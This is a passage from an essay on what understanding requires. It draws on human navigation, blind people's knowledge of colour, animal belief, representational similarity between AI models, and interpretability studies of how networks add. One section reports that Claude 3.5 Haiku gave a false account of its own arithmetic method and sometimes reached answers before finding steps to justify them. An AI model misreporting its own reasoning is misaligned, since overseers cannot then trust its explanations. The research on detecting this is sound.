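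A navigator who says an island moves is no more confused than someone who says the sun has gone down. In *Sailing the open ocean without instruments*, Hutchins took some of his clues about the navigators' system from German ethnographers who worked in the western Pacific around 1900. He believes he eventually found an adequate account of it, but says he can't be sure because he never sailed with the navigators.

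### People without a map in the head

People within the same culture can differ too. In 2006, Toru Ishikawa and Daniel Montello reported driving 24 students round an unfamiliar part of a Californian city once a week for ten weeks. The students followed two separate routes, and from the fourth week they also saw a road connecting them. After each drive they estimated directions and distances and sketched a map. Some were accurate almost from the first session, others were still poor at the tenth, and relatively few improved steadily.

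Steven Weisberg and Nora Newcombe found a similar spread with a virtual town called Silcton. People learn two routes through it and the paths that join them, then stand at one building and point to others they can't see. *Beyond small-scale spatial skills* describes three groups. "Integrators" point well both within a route and between routes, "non-integrators" point well only within a route, and "imprecise navigators" do badly at both. Of 294 undergraduates, 84 were integrators, 131 were non-integrators and 79 were imprecise. Geologists did better, as 16 of the 28 were integrators.

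One visit to a virtual town can't show that someone will never form a map of it. In *Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge*, non-integrators pointed more accurately between routes after a second visit, though the groups were small. Ishikawa and Montello's ten-week study is better evidence of a lasting difference. Someone who can't point from one road to the other probably understands less about the layout, so we shouldn't assume that non-integrators reach the same result in a different way. But if knowing one's way round a town required an integrated map of it, a large share of people would fail in places where they manage well.

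Even good navigators may not have a consistent mental map. In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that the hippocampus works as a cognitive map. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, they held that the brain imposes ordinary Euclidean geometry on all our experience of space. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues tested people in a space that violates that geometry. *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) compares such experiments to programmers feeding strange inputs to their own software to see how it fails.

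Warren's participants wore headsets and walked through a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes". Each wormhole moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90° in the virtual space, while they kept walking normally across the real room. Only one of 50 participants reported noticing anything odd about the space, according to *Metric information in cognitive maps*.

No flat map can fit a maze like this. Suppose the ordinary path to a statue adds up to ten metres east of the entrance, while the path through a wormhole adds up to ten metres north. A flat map would have to show the same statue in two places about 14 metres apart. To find out what the participants had learned, the researchers took them to one object, made the walls vanish and asked them to walk straight to another. The wormholes shifted these shortcuts strongly to one side, and sometimes reversed the order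 in which neighbouring objects should have appeared. Warren concluded that people store a "labelled graph", a cognitive graph with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction.

*Metric information in cognitive maps* offers a rival explanation, that people squeeze the conflicting distances into a distorted flat map. Such a map might put the statue north-east of the entrance, about seven metres from each of its two supposed positions. The two theories are hard to tell apart because, as *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes, a graph with accurate enough labels would let people point as well as a map would. Under either theory, the participants got around without a true map of the maze and didn't notice that no such map was possible.

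A contradictory layout therefore doesn't by itself distinguish a person from the system trained on taxi journeys, whose implied street map contained impossible streets. But Warren's participants had learned an impossible maze, whereas the taxis had driven through a real city.

### Colour without sight and walls without touch

John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but couldn't understand colour. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported almost the reverse. Their blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also reasoned similarly about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do.

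*Consensus Paper* reports that people blind from birth also know that red is closer to orange than to green. They can even pick up odd associations. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that early blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly.

Blind people's knowledge of size and colour has gaps. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. None of this answers David Bourget's argument that fully grasping a belief about colour requires experience of colour. But blind people do seem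 to grasp how colour depends on other things, such as an object's kind and purpose, which is what Stephen Grimm's account of understanding requires.

Some blind people use echolocation, as bats do, to perceive their surroundings. They click their tongues and listen for the echoes, which can reveal an object's position, distance, size, shape and even texture. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight people who had used echolocation daily for more than three years. They could detect a change of 3 centimetres in the distance of a disc half a metre away, which alters the echo's arrival time by less than a fifth of a millisecond. When the disc was smaller or further away, they clicked more often and more loudly.

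Experts also use echoes to walk round obstacles. *The Flexible Action System* describes this as close to how sighted people use vision, but recommends also carrying a cane for obstacles on the ground. Few people have this skill, but those who do show that a person can tell where a wall is without seeing or touching it.

### Sums on an imagined abacus

People can also use different algorithms for tasks other than navigation. A Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one in each column. To add 37 to 48, a user can start by raising the tens from four to seven. The units column shows eight and has no room for seven more, so the user takes away three and adds one to the tens. The beads now show 85. After enough practice, many people can do this on an imagined abacus.

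Skilled abacus users get the same answers as anyone else, so researchers identify their method by interfering with it. Giyoo Hatano and colleagues asked 54 abacus operators to remember digits while doing another task. The more skilled the operators were, the less a spoken task disturbed them and the more a visual one did, according to *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains*. This suggests that experts remember numbers as pictures of beads rather than as words. *Abacus in the Brain* describes a skilled user, recovering from a stroke, who had to remember digits for 15 seconds while looking at pictures. She recalled 12 sets correctly when the pictures showed faces or grey rectangles, but only six when they showed abacuses. She is only one patient, but pictures of abacuses should hardly disturb someone who remembers digits by repeating their names.

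### How far human variety takes the argument

These cases are a safer premise than the robin, because nobody seriously doubts that Hipour understood how to reach the islands around Puluwat, or that an abacus champion understands addition. So understanding can't require any one sense or format, since people can understand the sea without a chart, a room without sight, and a sum without words for the digits.

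A critic can accept this and still hold that understanding requires one of the formats humans use, or the ability to switch between them. Li and Gleitman's students could place the animals relative to their own bodies or to the library, and many asked which they should do. As far as anyone knows, a robin has only one description of its route, so it can't switch.

The people in these examples also have a lot in common, including language, similar bodies, and other people who correct their mistakes. A teacher can correct an apprentice navigator who loses count of the segments, and someone will soon correct a blind child who says that bananas are blue. This shared background may be what allows such different formats to support the same understanding, and a robin has very little of it. The case for the robin therefore has to rest on evidence about robins, such as what they do after someone moves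 them.

Blind people's knowledge of colour seems the best precedent for a language model's, since both learned about colour from what others said. But blind people have also handled bananas, chosen clothes and asked friends whether they match. Their knowledge counts against the claim that a system must see colours to understand anything about them, but it doesn't show that words would have been enough without these other experiences.

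## Must a system share human concepts to understand a domain?

Hipour and a ship's officer picture a voyage differently, but both think about islands, distances and storms. A critic can therefore accept that people think in many formats and still hold that they share most of their concepts, the categories they sort things into. On this view, a robin or a language model that sorted a domain into quite different categories wouldn't understand it, however well it performed there.

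### Many ways to sort the same evidence

The case for this view begins with the fact that the same evidence always fits more than one way of sorting things. In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented colour word, "grue". Anything examined before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who sorts by "green" expects the first emerald dug up in 2050 to be green, while someone who sorts by "grue" expects it to be blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since a person who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

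W. V. O. Quine gave a similar example in 1960. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others.

A system could agree with us on every case so far and then diverge, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who added 2 correctly up to 1000 and then wrote 1004. If a robin or a language model shares our concepts, we have some reason to expect it to continue as we do. Without shared concepts, its past success is weaker evidence of how it will handle new cases.

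This is a good reason to want shared concepts, but it doesn't show that understanding requires them. Goodman's puzzle shows that any system that learns must favour some kinds over others. Quine himself thought that people, like other animals, have an inborn sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection explains why it works as well as it does. Selection favours kinds that suit an animal's way of life, which needn't be the kinds humans use.

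### Davidson on alien schemes

Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't even make sense of a set of concepts wholly unlike our own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers whose languages translate into one another can share a conceptual scheme. A wholly alien scheme would be a language of which we could translate nothing.
2. To count as a scheme, it would have to organise the world or fit experience.
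3. Organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet apart from its contents. A language that organised the world would have to pick out many of the things that ours does.
4. Fitting all possible experience amounts to being true. An alien scheme would then be largely true but impossible to translate.
5. We have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it into words we understand.
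6. So the idea of a wholly alien scheme has no clear content.

Smaller differences in concepts make sense, but only against a background of agreement. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a passing ketch and calls it a yawl, we conclude that he uses the word differently, because we assume he sees much the same boat as we do. Davidson held that we must assume that speakers are right about most things in order to interpret them at all, a requirement philosophers call the principle of charity.

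Davidson considers a possible counterexample in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and that our doubts about Plutonian would then make us doubt our own translation of Saturnian. But his reply concerns only what we could recognise. In 1986, Thomas Nagel imagined a community of people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could not translate our physics, and one of them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that no such concepts existed. That person would be wrong, and we could be wrong in the same way about somebody else's concepts.

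Davidson's argument also supports the critic less than it first appears to. He concluded that if we can't intelligibly say that schemes differ, we can't say that everyone shares one either, which leaves no single human scheme to use as a standard.

### The dog, the tree and the bone

Davidson thought his view of interpretation counted against the idea that animals have beliefs. In his paper "Rational Animals", he discusses a story that the philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm finds it natural to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

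Davidson asked how the dog thinks of the tree. The tree may be both the oldest in sight and the one the cat climbed last time, but it would be odd to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. In his view, a creature needs many other beliefs about trees to think of something as a tree. He added that a believer must be able to recognise that it was mistaken, so it must have the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. *Davidson on Believers* explains that he denied that animals have "propositional attitudes", states such as believing or wanting that something is so, but did not deny that they have cognitive capacities.

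Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, illustrates the problem with Fido, a dog who digs where his master has buried a meaty bone. Fido knows nothing about what bones do in a body, would ignore the collarbone of a blue whale, and couldn't tell a real bone from a well-flavoured plastic one. So it seems wrong to say that he believes there is a bone in the yard. Even if psychologists found the exact list of shapes, textures and molecules that make Fido respond, we still couldn't say that he believes there is an object with those properties, since he knows no geometry or chemistry.

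Stich concludes that we can state what a creature believes only if its network of beliefs is much like ours. He doesn't conclude that a dog like Fido has no beliefs, because the same reasoning would deny beliefs to a future scientist teaching a theory radically different from anything we know. She would presumably understand physics better than we do, whether or not we could report what she thinks. This seems to me a decisive point against making shared concepts a condition of thought.

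For Stich, the word "belief" combines a state's role in producing behaviour with a content that we can put into words. The two usually go together in people, but the states of Fido, his example dog, seem to have the role without the content. Stich ends with his young son's answer to whether animals have beliefs, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Newen and Starzak (2022) reject both Davidson's argument and Stich's, partly because those arguments make human belief too intellectual. A three-year-old can believe that there is a bone in the garden before she knows what bones are for. A defender of Stich could point out that she will learn this and Fido won't, but we credit her with the belief before she learns it.

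Language models present the reverse of Fido's case. We can easily put into words what a model seems to believe, since it produces the sentences itself, but it is hard to show that anything inside it plays the role of a belief. Arguments from interpretation, which use ease of translation as the test, may therefore lead us to credit models with beliefs they lack, as well as to deny dogs beliefs they have.

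### Thoughts without sentences

The philosopher Jacob Beck (2019) offers a simpler explanation of why we can't say exactly what a dog thinks. He argues that animals think, but that their thoughts have a structure too unlike a sentence for us to state them precisely. He compares the task to describing the *Mona Lisa*, since words can approximate the painting but no sentence has exactly its content. Danón, in *El pensamiento animal y su expresión lingüística*, separates two explanations that Beck had considered in 2013. Animals might think about unfamiliar things, or they might think in a different format, which is the explanation Beck favours.

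Estimates of number illustrate a difference in format. Many animals can tell 10 seeds from 20 but not 10 from 11, because their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. "There are 10 seeds" is too precise a report of what such an animal thinks, and "there are some seeds" is too vague. Beck (2023) notes that a claim about format can concern how content is structured, which affects what a creature can do, without any claim about the physical medium. Experimenters can therefore study the format of an animal's thoughts by testing which distinctions it can make.

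Maps are another alternative to sentences. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that a creature could think with maps, because their parts combine systematically. Moving the symbol for a well changes where the map places the well and leaves the rest alone. A map also has content, since it can be wrong about the world. Malcolm's dog could have something like a map with the cat marked at a certain place. If so, the dog may classify the thing at that place neither as an oak nor as the oldest tree.

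Michael Rescorla applied this idea to an ancient story in which a dog tracks its quarry to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs two roads, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus took it to be reasoning "this way, that way or the other; not this or that; so the other". Rescorla replied in 2009 that the dog could instead assign probabilities to positions on a map. Suppose that each road starts with a probability of 1/3 and the dog detects a scent nine times out of ten when there is one. After it has sniffed two roads in vain, the probability of the third is

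1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83

The dog doesn't need a concept of "or" or "not" to run that way. But an ordinary map has no simple way to represent that the quarry isn't on any of these three roads, or that if it took the left road, it is heading for the river. Camp accepts that maps can't express everything sentences can.

### What animals may not represent

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2008 that human and animal minds differ in more than format. In their view, animals can represent relations they perceive, such as one thing being larger than another, but not relations between relations, or abstract roles that different things could fill. Humans can see that a lock is to a key as a tin is to a tin opener, although the objects look nothing alike.

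Experimenters trained pigeons to respond in one way to 16 identical pictures and in another way to 16 different ones. The birds could do this with new pictures, so they seemed to have the concepts "same" and "different". But they did much worse when the displays contained only a few pictures. Penn and colleagues concluded that such animals respond to how varied a display is. Entropy, one measure of variety, is zero for any number of identical pictures and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for 16 different ones, but only log₂ 2 = 1 bit for two different ones. An animal that responds to variety should therefore find pairs hard, while a person who has the concept "different" finds two pictures as easy as 16.

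Later experiments count against the general claim that animals cannot grasp relations such as sameness. In 2015, researchers reported that crows trained only to match identical items then matched pairs by the relation between their items. Shown two items of the same shape, for instance, they chose a pair of the same size. In a 2016 study, newly hatched ducklings that had seen a pair of identical objects preferred to follow new identical pairs. Sceptics have suggested simpler perceptual explanations for the ducklings' preference.

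Even if Penn and colleagues are right that most animals lack concepts of abstract roles, how much that lack matters depends on the domain. A creature without these concepts couldn't understand a legal contract or an analogy. But a fruit bat that represents where its trees are doesn't obviously need them to navigate between those trees. A critic who thinks it does would have to show which part of the navigation depends on them.

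### When are two representations similar enough?

Perhaps a system needn't have exactly our concepts, as long as its own are close. In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) proposes that someone understands an utterance if it produces in them an internal representation "similar enough" to the one the speaker intended. He offers this as a sufficient condition for understanding human language and says he isn't discussing every kind of understanding. But he also says that someone who unthinkingly blurts out the right answer hasn't understood, which suggests the representation is necessary too.

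Moore's proposal needs a way to measure similarity. Two people's brains have different cells, and two AI models may represent the same picture by different quantities of numbers, so it isn't possible to compare them one element at a time. Researchers instead compare the distances between items within each system. Suppose that three systems represent a robin, a sparrow and a salmon as follows:

| Pair | System A | System B | System C |
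|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Robin and salmon | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Sparrow and salmon | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The usual correlation between two lists is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. B's distances are all twice A's, so A and B correlate at 1 although their units differ. C groups the sparrow with the salmon, and its correlation with A is negative. The distances in A and C each average 3⅓. The products of their paired deviations from that average add up to −7.33, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 8.67, so the correlation is −7.33 / 8.67, or about −0.85.

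Neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis. Three distances are far too few to rule out coincidence, but n objects give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 objects give 4,950 distances.

The method also answers part of an old objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are positions in a space of possible brain states, and that people's concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this presupposes what it is meant to explain, because similarity between some concepts would depend on people having other concepts that are identical. If two people have similar concepts of dogs because both place dogs high on "loyal" and low on "fierce", they must already have the same concepts of loyalty and fierceness.

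In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied with an experiment. They trained small neural networks to sort colour samples under five colour names, varying how the colour measurements were encoded and how many internal units each network had. The networks had no dimensions in common, yet the distances between colours within one network often correlated strongly with those in another. Researchers can therefore compare systems without first matching their dimensions.

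However, two sets of representations can have matching distances and still be about different things. The 12 hours on a clock face and the 12 months of the year both form a circle, so their distances can correlate perfectly. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem because they knew which colour sample each network was receiving. In general, such a comparison needs outside information about what causes each state.

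Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses this gap to argue that language models understand nothing. He imagines two communities, perhaps humans and intelligent ants, that live in very different worlds and share no concepts. By coincidence, they have the same number of concepts, use the same words, and put the words together with the same probabilities. A language model trained on the humans' text would be just like one trained on the ants' text. According to Nissani, nothing could determine whether one of the model's words stands for a human concept or an ant one, so it stands for neither.

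The coincidence would be extraordinary, since languages have tens of thousands of words and far more patterns among them, but Nissani's argument requires only that it be possible. Davidson would question whether it makes sense to describe two speaking communities as sharing no concepts. A more direct reply is that the model learned from one community's text and not the other's. If history helps fix what a representation is about, then the model's representations are about what that community's words are about. The argument does show that patterns among words aren't enough by themselves, but it doesn't show that a model with the right history understands nothing.

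### Are AI models converging?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text, because both are learning the statistics of the same world. If models were converging on one way of representing the world, and people shared it, there would be less reason to worry about whether models have human concepts.

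Huh and colleagues' main measure uses pictures with matching captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model represents as most similar, then counted how many of those pictures' captions were among the ten that a language model represents as most similar to the original caption. Better language models agreed more with the image models. But as the researchers noted, the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.1 out of ten, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete.

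Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some other evidence for convergence was an effect of model size. Certain measures give even unrelated models a positive score, and that score rises when the models use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and more pairs make a high match by chance more likely, so deeper models look more alike.

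To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time. If 95% of shuffled scores fall below 0.5, for example, a real score of 0.6 is corrected to (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. On CKA, a measure of overall structure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with image models on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

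Gröger and colleagues call this a refinement of the original hypothesis, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still describes the evidence for some convergence as overwhelming. How to interpret that evidence is less clear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in whether they look at small neighbourhoods or the whole structure, and also in what they compare there, so either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

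*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models resembled one another most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, compared with 0.612 after training. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. Gröger and colleagues found that model size inflates CKA, so some of the 0.864 may come from the measure. Either way, a high score doesn't show that two models have learned the same things about the world.

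How similar two models are depends on which differences count, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must decide this first. If they ignore too many differences, the comparison becomes trivial. For example, a measure that ignores every reversible stretching or shearing can't distinguish models that represent each item by at least as many numbers as there are test items. If researchers require distances to match exactly, models of different designs will almost always fail. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly points out that the neighbour measure doesn't require distances to match, although the original theory implied that they would.

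Even models that agree perfectly could be tracking the wrong thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may lead us to mistake accidental correlations for genuine representation. For example, two models might agree closely about cows only because both respond to grass, as does the classifier that misses a cow on a beach.

### How models and people sort objects

Researchers often use an odd-one-out task to compare a system's concepts with people's. Given a robin, a sparrow and a salmon, most people would pick the salmon, which implies that they judge the other two most similar. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues gave this task to a language model and a model that also accepts images, using 1,854 everyday objects. They collected 4.7 million judgements, covering less than half a per cent of the about 1.06 billion possible trios, but this was enough to estimate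 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as those related to animals or food, and the objects fell into groups much like those found in human judgements.

Florian Mahner and colleagues found larger differences in a network trained to classify photographs. Human choices depended mainly on what kind of thing an object was, while the network's depended more on visual properties such as shape and texture. Some of the network's dimensions looked meaningful until the researchers examined them closely. For example, a dimension that seemed to stand for animals could respond to pictures that had nothing to do with animals and miss some that did. People who name a model's dimensions from a few good examples may therefore overestimate how human-like those dimensions are.

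The two results don't conflict, because the models had different training. Du's models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which contains people's ways of sorting things. They may have largely learned human categories from that writing rather than discovered them independently.

Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the models' representations reflected such differences only weakly. The models also compressed the items more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues suggested that people keep extra detail because it helps them in varied situations.

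This difference in concepts isn't clearly a failure to understand birds. A penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, and ornithologists classify it that way. Typicality matters more for understanding what people mean, since someone who says that a bird has got into the kitchen probably doesn't mean a penguin.

The best evidence that human concepts help a machine comes from Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues. They adjusted image models to match human similarity judgements, especially broad distinctions such as living versus non-living things. The adjusted models learned new categories from fewer examples and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture. Human ways of sorting evidently contain useful information about the world. However, most of the tests used human categories, so they couldn't show whether a nonhuman way of sorting would work as well for other purposes.

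### Features that people can't see

Image classifiers sometimes use patterns that no person would notice. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to see that nevertheless cause a classifier to mistake, say, a dog for a cat. Many took such mistakes as proof that the classifier had learned nothing about dogs. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation:

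1. They took an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked a label at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly, so that a trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They did this for a whole training set, so that to a person nearly all the labels looked random.
4. They trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs.

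The new network classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, while guessing among the ten categories would give 10%. It could only have learned this from the faint patterns added in step 2, so the same patterns must occur in real photographs of cats. The original network therefore made its mistakes by using information that was really in the images.

This system clearly succeeds with features people don't share, but it is less clear what those features are about. Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that they might be real patterns beyond human perception, or artefacts of how the networks process images. Artefacts can be informative too. For example, a siren's pitch drops as an ambulance passes, although the siren itself hasn't changed. Someone who understands this effect can use it to work out the ambulance's speed, while someone who doesn't will draw false conclusions about the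 siren.

In Goodman's puzzle, "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald observed so far. Similarly, the classifier's faint patterns match "cat" across one collection of photographs. It would count against the classifier if those patterns stopped predicting cats when somebody used another camera, because the network would have learned something about that collection and not much about cats. If the patterns keep working, it would be chauvinist to dismiss them because people can't see them, since nobody objects to a robin's use of the magnetic field on those grounds.

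### When people are what the system has to understand

The case for requiring shared concepts is much stronger when a system is trying to understand people. To understand what a speaker means by "bird", "rude" or "a pleasant walk", it has to get the speaker's concepts right, because they are part of what it is trying to understand. A language model could find the shortest route to the cathedral by sorting streets in a way no person has, but to recommend a pleasant route it would have to represent what people find pleasant.

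The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it predicts human moves less accurately than Maia, a weaker program that Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained for that purpose in 2020. At its best, Maia predicted about half of ordinary players' moves correctly, while Stockfish's preferred move matched the human one about two times in five, or less.

Even here, a system doesn't need to sort the world as people do. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston, the substance that 18th-century chemists thought escaped from burning things, without believing in it or using the idea to explain a fire. She has to represent the chemists' concept and how they would apply it. Davidson would add that she can do this only because she agrees with them about much else, such as what wood and flames are. His argument seems much more convincing about this kind of understanding than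 about a robin's understanding of its route, because only the historian's task is interpretation.

The same animal can have some targets that depend on human needs and others that don't. A dog walking alone through a park needs no human concepts to avoid the trees. A guide dog also has to steer its owner around branches that the dog could walk under, so it must learn to avoid gaps that are too low for its owner. It doesn't have to think of those gaps the way its owner does.

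## What routes do AI models take to human answers?

A guide dog's trainer has to infer from its behaviour how it tells safe gaps from unsafe ones. Researchers who study an AI model can also record every number it computes, change some of them and see what happens to its output. They call this mechanistic interpretability. One of its main tools is the probe, a small separate program that learns to read a fact, such as where a piece stands on a board, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the numbers to represent a different fact and check whether the output changes to match.

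### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network does modular addition, which is addition on a loop. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 7 is 4. A child would probably add the numbers to get 16 and then take away 12. The network's method treats numbers as rotations:

1. Each hour is 30° of the clock face, so 9 is a turn of 270° from the top and 7 is a turn of 210°.
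2. Together they make 270° + 210° = 480°.
3. A full circle is 360°, so a turn of 480° ends in the same place as a turn of 120°.
4. The number at 120° is 4.

The method needs no separate step for taking away 12, because a circle repeats itself. The real network used a loop of 113 numbers, on which 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13. It represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

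cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle isn't precise enough. With 113 numbers on it, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, so when the answer is 13, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 13. Suppose the network adds a second circle on which every angle is 20 times as large. On that circle, 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998, because the 17 steps from 13 to 30 lead almost back to the same point. On the original circle, 30 scores only 0.59. When the two scores are added, 13 gets 2, clearly more than 14 (about 1.44) or 30 (about 1.58). The network that Nanda's team analysed combined five circles.

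Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how the network first memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Nanda's team disabled parts of the network at different stages and found that the rotation method had been forming gradually before this jump, which came as the network lost its memorised answers. The training penalised large internal weights, which favoured one compact procedure over many stored sums.

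The same network went from something close to a lookup table to a general method while its score on the training sums stayed at 100%. Testing it on new sums revealed the change, which its answers to the training sums could not have done.

Networks that learn modular addition don't all do it in the same way. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which circles a network uses depends on the random numbers it starts training with. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits. In one alternative, called the "pizza", the network finds the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 7 lies towards 8, and the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all pairs with the same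 sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Whether "clock" and "pizza" are different methods or versions of one depends on how much detail the description includes. Bechtel and Mundale made the same complaint about comparing octopus hunger with human hunger.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A network that only does modular addition is very different from a chatbot. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses several paths at once. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one path estimates that the sum is around 92, while others work out its ending, including the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, but if it fell below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

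When the Anthropic researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The researchers had found it using a different method. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do sums by whatever method improved its predictions. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, mentions another calculation in which the model settled on the answer before finding steps that led to it.

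This matters for accounts of understanding that require an ability to explain. The model's explanation of 36 + 59 explains well why the answer is 95, and a pupil could learn from it, but it is false as an account of how the model did the sum. Alison Hills's conditions concern explaining why the answer is 95, so the model could still meet them. But a researcher can't learn a model's internal route by asking it, and people's reports of their own methods aren't fully reliable either.

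*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of language models other than Claude, argues that they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each recognise a pattern and favour certain answers. One unit might respond when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when it ends in 5. No single rule gives the answer, but together they favour the right one. This resembles what Anthropic found in Claude, so the dispute is partly about whether such a collection of rules counts as an algorithm.

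Generality seems a better test of understanding than elegance. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100, and most people have memorised those too. Anthropic's team also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reused the part that handles 6 + 9 in text that wasn't obviously arithmetic. In one example, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. That volume came out in 1995, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Dismissing this method because children don't add that way would be mechanistic chauvinism. A more serious worry is that a set of rough rules may fail on longer numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and newer ones may add differently.

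### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to give directions in Manhattan. This is the taxi system whose implied street map was impossible. The networks never saw the researchers' street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They received only the start and destination of each journey, followed by a list of moves such as "north, north-west, north". One network learned from the shortest routes between places where real taxis had picked up and dropped off passengers. Another learned from routes that were shortest after the researchers slightly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third learned from journeys that wandered at random.

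For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, between 96% and 99% of the routes were possible. The shortest-route network found the shortest route 97% of the time. It can't have been repeating whole stored journeys, because its training data included no journey between the two places in any of these pairs.

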